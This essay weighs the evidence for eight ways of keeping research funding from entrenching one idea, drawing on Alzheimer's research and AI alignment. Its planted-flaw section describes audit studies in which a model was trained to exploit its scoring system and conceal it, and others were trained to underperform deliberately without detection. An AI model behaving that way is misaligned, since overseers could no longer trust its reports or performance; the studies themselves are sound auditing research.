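Funders, journals and laboratories have tried many ways to stop a field from settling too early on one idea, but few have measured the results. In *New Science's Report on the NSF*, Faherty (2026) argues that nobody can yet judge most proposed reforms of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), because funders run few experiments on their own methods and scientists have no accepted measure of good research.

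This table ranks eight safeguards by how good the evidence is that each does its own job:

| Safeguard | Best evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Image checks before publication | Journals counted the problems they caught and the time it took | Catches bad papers but does not help neglected ideas |
| 2. Outcomes and stopping rules fixed in advance | Trial results before and after registration became standard | Other things changed at the same time |
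| 3. Long grants to people | Matched comparison of 417 elite scientists | Not randomised |
| 4. Planted-flaw tests | A few blind contests | The flaws are artificial |
| 5. Partial lotteries | Surveys, applicant data and a small randomised study | Effect on ideas unclear |
| 6. Experiments designed by opponents | A few large examples | Nothing to compare them with |
| 7. One reviewer's decisive vote | Funders use it | No published results |
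| 8. Several independent funders | Models and argument | Untested |

The two safeguards with the strongest evidence make bad results easier to spot. There is much weaker evidence for safeguards that would move money towards rival ideas, though long grants are a partial exception.

### Checking images before publication

The *Journal of Cell Biology* began screening images in accepted papers in 2002. Its editors had to ask for at least one new figure in about a quarter of the papers, and in about 1 per cent they found manipulation that affected the conclusions. *Molecular and Cellular Biology* later screened 83 accepted papers over two months and found problems in 12. Each problem took staff about 30 minutes to resolve, compared with six hours for one found after publication.

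Screening papers for copied images takes little effort, and since 2024 the *Science* journals have used software to do much of it. The software doesn't detect selective reporting, and it may miss an image fabricated from scratch. It might have caught the 2006 paper on Aβ∗56, but the amyloid hypothesis would have kept most of its lead, which came from genetics. In alignment research, the nearest equivalent is to publish code, data and models so that outsiders can rerun an experiment, but nobody has counted how many errors this catches.

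### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

A researcher who measures six independent outcomes and reports the best one has a 26 per cent chance of a false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Registration reduces this risk by making researchers name their main outcome publicly before a trial begins.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared 55 large heart-disease trials funded by one NIH institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Registration probably explains part of this fall, but treatment for heart disease had also improved, which made it harder for a new drug to outperform existing care.

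Stopping rules are weak when a company can change a trial's main goal partway through, as happened with solanezumab, or seek approval after stopping early, as happened with aducanumab. A strict rule will also sometimes end a trial of a drug that works.

These rules apply to single trials, but entrenchment affects whole programmes. The companies testing BACE inhibitors could have agreed to pause enrolment once the first large trial failed, which would have spared thousands of volunteers. A funder of alignment research could likewise ask applicants which result would make them abandon a method. Both ideas are sensible, but they are supported only by argument, not by evidence.

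### Long grants to people

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all of the money into it anyway, and the work later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) use his story in *Incentives and Creativity* to ask whether scientists would take more such risks if they were penalized less for failure.

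Azoulay and colleagues studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity that funds biologists for five years at a time and lets them change direction freely. Its first review is lenient, and scientists it drops get two more years of funding. NIH's standard grants at the time lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project. They compared 69 HHMI scientists with 348 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on NIH. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI group, then compared how each group's output had changed.

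HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group and nearly twice as many that ranked among the most cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as expected of people taking bigger risks. Their topics changed more too. The two groups' output diverged only four or five years after appointment, so a funder that judged the programme after three years would have concluded it made no difference.

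This is the best evidence that how scientists are funded can change what they work on. But HHMI did not choose scientists at random, and its committee may have picked those who were about to branch out anyway. HHMI also gave its scientists more money and prestige, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists funded by NIH.

Long grants could even strengthen a dominant idea. HHMI tended to pick researchers who had already published highly cited papers, and in Alzheimer's research around 2000, many such researchers worked on amyloid. A funder worried about entrenchment would have to choose some researchers whose records look weaker because their field ignored their subject.

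Choosing people instead of projects might at least save effort. In a Dutch competition for grants of €800,000, half of the panellists saw a CV and a one-paragraph summary instead of the full proposal, and their rankings did not detectably differ from the others'. According to *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), NSF is now expanding awards of five years or longer, but it has no results yet.

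### Lotteries among good applications

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak applications, and the funder then draws winners at random from the rest. Small prejudices can decide the result when reviewers rank proposals they can barely tell apart, and the lottery removes that step.

Austria's science fund, the FWF, uses a lottery in its 1000 Ideas programme, which gives grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, describes the steps:

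1. The fund's board checks anonymous applications for plausibility and risk.
2. An international jury decides which of them deserve funding.
3. A draw settles the final choice, although the jury can also fund some applications outright.

Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) evaluated the programme in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, which the fund commissioned. Winners' later work combined distant disciplines more than unsuccessful applicants' work did, and its citations varied more than those of the fund's ordinary grantees. About a fifth of winners said their project had failed in some way. Among those surveyed, 81 per cent of winners and 57 per cent of losers considered the lottery acceptable.

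Vingre and colleagues go further and claim that the lottery itself favours novelty. Among applicants in the draw, those whose earlier work combined unusual disciplines won more often. A fair draw cannot cause this, because it gives every entrant the same chance. The pattern is probably due to luck or to odds that differed between years. A lottery can help novel ideas only by replacing a ranking that would have penalised them.

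The evaluation's survey gives some reason to doubt that this jury penalised risk. Of the respondents the jury had funded outright, 57 per cent strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46 per cent of those in the draw and 40 per cent of those rejected. However, only 30 applicants funded outright and 39 in the draw answered, and winners may remember their ideas as bolder than they were.

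The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for its small grants since 2022. British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 19 per cent of applications, up from 13 per cent, and received 17 per cent of awards, up from 11 per cent. Both shares rose by six percentage points, so the change came from who applied and not from the draw. These figures describe the researchers, not their ideas, and the academy has not yet analysed the research they produced.

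A lottery also creates a fair comparison group. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, followed 88 researchers in New Zealand for an average of 3.8 years after they had won or lost a draw for health research grants. Co-author Philip Clarke told HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive. Even a clear result would have shown only the effect of the money, not whether a lottery chooses better than a panel. *Assessment lotteries*, a guide from CoARA, a coalition for reforming research assessment, acknowledges that the effect of lotteries is still largely unknown.

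Lotteries have a more basic weakness as a safeguard against entrenchment, because reviewers still decide who enters the draw. The reviewers who called Ruth Itzhaki's subject fringe would probably have kept her out of the draw.

### Planting a flaw and trying to find it

In a planted-flaw test, one team secretly trains a fault into a model, and other teams try to find it with whatever methods they prefer. This gives alignment researchers a question with a known answer, which they usually lack, so the results can publicly show a less popular method outperforming a popular one.

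In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a test in which they trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. They then gave four teams three days to discover what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The result suggests that outside auditors need more than conversation with a model, although four teams are too few to rank methods.

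The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder test later that year. Its testers trained some of five models to underperform deliberately, and the team looking for those models could not reliably identify them. The two results are encouraging about the test because the people who use it can fail it.

However, people design the planted faults, and a fault that arises by itself in a more capable system may be harder to find. Researchers could also become good at finding the kinds of fault that other researchers tend to plant. Each test takes several days of skilled work, much less than a drug trial. Funders could require such a test before expanding a popular agenda, but no funder has yet shown that the results change where its money goes.

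### Experiments designed by opponents

Opponents who design an experiment together have to agree in advance on what each side predicts, which makes it harder to explain the result away. The best-known recent example compared two theories of consciousness. Their supporters began planning it in 2018. A neutral group tested 256 people and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Some of each theory's predictions failed. The leading supporters kept their theories, but other scientists now know which predictions were wrong.

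A similar project brought together 11 people who worried that AI could cause an existential catastrophe and 11 sceptics. They identified questions whose answers would shift their views, but eight weeks of discussion in 2023 hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups. At the end, the typical worried participant put the risk by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the typical sceptic put it at about 0.1 per cent.

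These projects seem better at clarifying a dispute than at ending it, and they take years of work. Amyloid's advocates and critics have mostly argued in reviews and letters. Before Lilly reports the result of TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, they could still agree on what they would conclude from each possible outcome.

### A decisive vote for one reviewer

*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that averaging reviewers' scores works against novel ideas. A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer get a proposal funded even if the others dislike it. If one reviewer in ten would champion an unusual idea, a panel of ten has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one champion, though that person may use the ticket on another proposal. Itzhaki had a champion in 2004, and a golden ticket might have won her the fellowship.

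In Denmark, the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment* programme gives each panel member one such vote and hides applicants' names, which makes it harder to reward friends. Aarhus University's *New Research Project* announces a study of the scheme, but the study has not published results. According to CoARA's *Wildcard in the review panel*, a reviewer who waits until after the discussion to use the vote will not waste it on a proposal that would win anyway, but may lose confidence on learning that everybody else dislikes the idea.

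American agencies are about to try golden tickets more widely. NSF says it will experiment with them, and that its new Office of Metascience is meant to keep what works and drop what does not. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump officials plan to shift more research funding to individual scientists* reports that the White House has told agencies to try alternatives to peer review. The same administration has proposed letting political appointees approve awards. That would also bypass a cautious panel, but awards could then depend on one official's prejudices instead of those of many scientists.

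People may also be reluctant to use this kind of freedom. From 1990 to 2006, NSF staff could fund small, risky projects without outside review. The Good Science Project reports that they did so far less often than expected.

### More funders, or more independent ones?

Alzheimer's research had several funders in the 1990s and 2000s, but many of them took advice from the same people. Private donors with no stake in amyloid kept Rachael Neve's laboratory open, which suggests that a second funder helps mainly if its advisers think differently from the first funder's.

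NIH and the charities have since broadened the range of research they fund. In 2014 NIH joined companies and charities in a partnership that searched human brain tissue for drug targets without first choosing a theory. The partnership has listed more than 500 candidate targets. In 2019 NIH funded two centres to develop research tools for targets that few people had studied. The Alzheimer's Association started a programme in 2012 for early trials of new approaches.

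Amyloid's share of the drugs in trials has roughly halved since 2016. But nobody can say how much these programmes contributed to the fall, because budgets were growing and amyloid drugs were failing at the same time. Research on other targets has not yet produced an approved drug that slows the disease.

The boldest proposal in alignment is that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large. It comes from an adviser to wealthy donors who also runs a small fund and acknowledges that this gives him a financial interest. He considers funding too concentrated when nobody else could become a grantee's main funder if the current one left, and he thinks this is true of many of Coefficient's grantees. He has sat in meetings where organisations planned their strategy around what Coefficient would think. He also doubts that a large funder can more than double its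 giving in a year, so a single one might leave much of the expected money from AI companies unspent.

The most serious objection is known as the unilateralist's curse. If several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs to persuade only the most optimistic of them. Suppose each funder has a 10 per cent chance of backing such a project by mistake:

| Independent funders | Chance that at least one backs it |
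|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 15 | 79% |

The same arithmetic applies to a good project that most funders misjudge, so having independent funders helps neglected ideas and harmful ones equally. Which effect matters more depends on the project. A mistaken mathematical theory of agents can do little damage, but work that makes AI more capable might do a lot.

The adviser replies that there would be fewer than 15 large funders, who could compare notes. That would reduce the danger but make their judgements less independent, and independence was the reason for having several funders. New funders might also hire Coefficient's staff, duplicate its grants and make worse decisions at first. A second large funder still seems worth having, especially for theoretical work, but no study has compared a field before and after its funding was split in this way.

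Regranting spreads funding decisions without a new foundation by having a donor give budgets to several individuals, who can each make grants without a committee's approval. Manifund, which works partly this way, made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, while the average grant on Coefficient's public lists was about $1.8 million. Regranting suits a newcomer who needs a few months' salary, but it cannot sustain a large laboratory. Nobody has compared its results with those of ordinary grants.

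The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels use something like a golden ticket. Each recommender estimates how valuable extra money would be to each applicant, and software divides the budget, favouring projects that at least one recommender strongly supports over those that all of them mildly like. By one outside tally, about 86 per cent of the $34 million the fund allocated in 2025 still went to AI. The method can preserve disagreements among the recommenders, but it can't protect ideas that none of them supports.

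The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project tries to bring in people from outside the field by inviting proposals from subjects such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Bringing in outsiders could widen the range of methods, although the institute's staff wrote the list of problems. It is too early to judge the research. The project could learn what its grants achieve if it drew lots among applicants near its cut-off and followed both winners and losers. It would need to pool several rounds, because New Zealand's 88 researchers were too few to give an answer.
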